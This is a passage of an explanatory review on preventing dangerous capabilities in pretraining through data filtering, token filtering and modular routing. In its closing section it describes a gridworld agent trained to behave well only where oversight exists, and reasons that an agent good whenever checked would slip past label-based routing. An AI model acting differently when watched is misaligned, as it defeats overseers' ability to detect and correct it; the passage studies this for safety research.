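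Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained an 800-million-weight model with a separate small module for each of four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Switching off a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering the training data did. One training run produced a set of models that would have taken five runs with filtering.

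When half the training data had no labels, routing worked clearly better than filtering. With its modules off, the routed model did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for the filtered model. Both figures are high, so a model can still learn a lot from unlabelled text. With complete labels, removal improved as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, though Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They don't know whether the separation would survive later training to follow instructions.

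Another variant applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes training designated experts on hazardous text while the shared weights stay frozen. With the designated experts switched off, the original experts train on general text so that their existing hazardous knowledge fades. This method comes later than the others because it acts on knowledge the model has already acquired.

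### Keeping the data out

A network can't learn specialised facts from documents it never sees. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest open test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, using 550 billion tokens per model, and wanted the models to learn nothing about a set of biology topics that serve as a harmless stand-in for bioweapons knowledge.

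Their filter has two stages. A word list flags every document that contains at least two suspicious terms, and a small language model then decides which of the flagged documents to remove. The strictest version skips the second stage and removes everything the list flags, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. The full filtering process used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. However, the filter also removes many harmless documents. Shilov and colleagues cite a precision of 44% for it at the setting that catches 98% of the target documents, so more than half of what it removes is off target.

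The filtered models did no better than chance when they rated each possible answer without seeing the others. Their scores on unrelated subjects showed no apparent decline. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid one of those safeguards, had no effect on the filtered models. By contrast, 30 examples restored much of the harmful behaviour that Orgad and colleagues had pruned.

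O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands more. They think good data would be harder to obtain. The dataset they used, including its test questions and material for other subjects, cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous one would require rarer expertise. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants, from its training data, but other researchers improved some of its dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes.

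Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A safeguard added after training to disrupt the processing of such text prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and an abstract in the prompt at the same time. This weakness is less serious when the information is easy to find, because a person could read it without the model, unless the model can draw conclusions from the text that the person could not. Shilov and colleagues expect selective gradient masking to have the same weakness.

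### Filtering words instead of documents

A mostly harmless document may contain a few dangerous sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. They therefore filtered individual tokens, either ignoring the model's errors on them during training or replacing them with a placeholder. They tried to keep the model from learning medicine while preserving its knowledge of biology.

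In the largest model tested, with 1.8 billion weights, replacing the tokens left medical performance at the level an ordinary model reaches with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents left it at the level reached with about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. Token filtering was also ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

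Rathi and Radford found that, in medicine, filtered models learned to refuse better than an unfiltered one, despite the concern that a model may need to understand a dangerous subject to refuse requests about it. Labelling errors made filtering less effective. Lowering the threshold for removal made up for much of this in models trained with enough computation, but it also removed more harmless text.

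*DETER* (2026) also cites Rathi and Radford's finding that the suppression is weaker if developers start ignoring the chosen tokens later in training. This supports acting early, although the early change has to be to the data. *DETER* explores whether developers, instead of discarding the excluded text, could use it to make a model harder to fine-tune on the subject.

### Comparison with removal at initialisation

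Filtering and routing do not need to meet the first of the four conditions for early removal, which is that the danger traces back to particular initial weights. With filtering, it does not matter which weights would have learned the subject, and with routing, the developer chooses which weights learn it.

These methods require somebody to label dangerous data rather than recognise dangerous weights. Labelling is still difficult, as the 44% precision shows, but people can check the labels by reading the text, and routing can tolerate missing labels because of absorption.

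The three methods differ most in whether the dangerous ability forms elsewhere in the network. An early mask leaves the dangerous documents in the training data, and training on them pushes the network to rebuild the ability. Filtering removes that pressure, except from documents the filter misses. Routing lets the reserved units learn the ability, which reduces the pressure on the other weights to change. The fine-tuning tests show that a network trained with filtering or routing can still learn the subject later. This is probably also true with an early mask, since it can't remove the general ability to learn.

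The network must also still learn useful knowledge, and both approaches have trouble where this overlaps with dangerous knowledge. General biology includes much of what somebody would need to make a biological weapon. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing can separate the two more finely than filtering, but they accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm another. In the Wikipedia experiment, masking preserved more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the stricter filter, but less than the weaker one.

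The models in these experiments were all much smaller than leading commercial systems, and most of the experiments removed harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities, such as Spanish or medicine. The evidence for these methods is still much better than the evidence for removal at initialisation.

### Traits that no label marks

Filtering works best for knowledge that comes from a small, recognisable part of the data. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish this kind of knowledge from propensities, such as a tendency to write toxic text or comply with harmful requests. They examined models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that a propensity doesn't depend on precise facts, so a model can develop it from many kinds of text.

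Deception is a propensity of this kind. Novels, histories, negotiations and game reports all describe people who hide their aims, and a model trained without them would have little knowledge of human behaviour. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that changing the data may make deception less likely. But the training objective could also produce a deceptive agent, if hiding its aim improved its score, and removing a document could not prevent that.

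Routing can act on behaviour as well as text. Cloud and colleagues tested this with a simulated agent on a five-by-five grid, where it was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The training program could tell which of the two the agent had reached only in some episodes, and the agent could see whether a square was under oversight. Ordinary reward training produced an agent that avoided the ghost under oversight but went to a nearby ghost otherwise, much as a deceptive agent would.

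With routing, the program sent updates from the overseen episodes to one of two modules, depending on whether the agent had reached the diamond or the ghost. In the other episodes, it trained the whole network as usual. The researchers then used only the diamond module. With oversight of 5% of squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as much oversight, and it learned something useful even at 1%.

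This is the most encouraging result for anyone worried about deception, because the unwanted behaviour was concentrated in one module even though the program could rarely observe it. But the program had some examples to label, because the agent began by moving more or less at random and so sometimes reached ghosts under oversight. An agent that already behaved well whenever anyone was checking would provide no such examples. The program would label its good behaviour as harmless and train the computation behind it into the part of the network that the developer intends to keep.
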